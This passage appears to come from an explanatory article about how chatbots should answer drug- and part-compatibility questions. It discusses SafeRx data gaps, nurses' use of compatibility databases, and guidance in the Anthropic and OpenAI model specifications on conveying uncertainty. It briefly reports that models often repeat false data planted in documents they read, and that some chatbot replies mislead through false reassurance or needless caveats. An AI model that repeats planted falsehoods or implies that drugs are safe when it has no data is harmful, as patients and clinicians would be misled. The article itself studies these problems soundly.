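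The same three people rated the urgency of 90 interactions, and each agreed with SafeRx's rating on 87. This is encouraging, but they worked from SafeRx's own descriptions, so the test couldn't reveal cases where the software had misread its source. About 98.5% of the interacting pairs come from only one source, so there is rarely a second one to check against. The developers have left testing in hospitals to future studies.

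They also report a small omission. One of SafeRx's sources lists gelatin and the antibiotic vancomycin as incompatible because solid particles form immediately. SafeRx had no entry for gelatin, so it left this pair out of its combined compatibility data. Someone who searched that data would find no warning and might conclude that the mixture was safe.

For many other pairs, no evidence exists. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses in using clinical decision support* (Peyravi Latif, Degl’Innocenti and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that 50–66% of the drug combinations commonly given through one line in adult intensive care have no published evidence of safety. In the paper's own survey of 126 nurses at a Swedish hospital, most used a national compatibility database, but two-thirds had at some point given drugs through a line without knowing whether they were compatible.

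For these pairs, a chatbot should say "I found no data on mixing these drugs, so use separate lines or ask the hospital pharmacist." If it says only "I found no incompatibility", a hurried nurse could easily think the drugs are compatible.

A record can also be out of date, which was one worry among Swedish nurses who didn't use the database. Giving the record's date would let readers judge this. The date wouldn't help if the record was false from the start, and Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* that models often repeat false data planted in the documents they read. For a high-stakes decision, it is therefore worth checking a second source or measuring the actual part.

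### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both companies ask for something close to this kind of answer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also says that being unhelpful has real downsides, and it counts needless caveats and vague replies as signs of too much caution.

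The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives a wrong medication dose as an example of a harmful mistake in carrying out a legitimate request (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, Rufus's second reply about the bike trainers was better than a wrong "yes" but worse than a correct "these should work".

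One of OpenAI's examples resembles the Tourer problem. A company has told its chatbot to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the chatbot says it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. OpenAI marks a plain refusal as unhelpful and the distance in kilometres without an explanation as misleading. A chatbot that can't confirm the rotor size can similarly say so, then give the information it has.

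Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two guidelines from an earlier edition of the Model Spec that also bear on compatibility: "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

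In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October edition similar in substance to the previous one, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A good example to add would be a user asking whether a part is compatible without giving the measurement needed to answer.

It is less clear how well the models follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking). But GPT-5 Thinking also graded the replies, so it may have favoured its own. The prompts covered 225 rules and averaged fewer than three per rule, which is too few to show how reliably a model admits uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

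They ran this test before the October revision. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new edition and that it is exploring new ways to train them.
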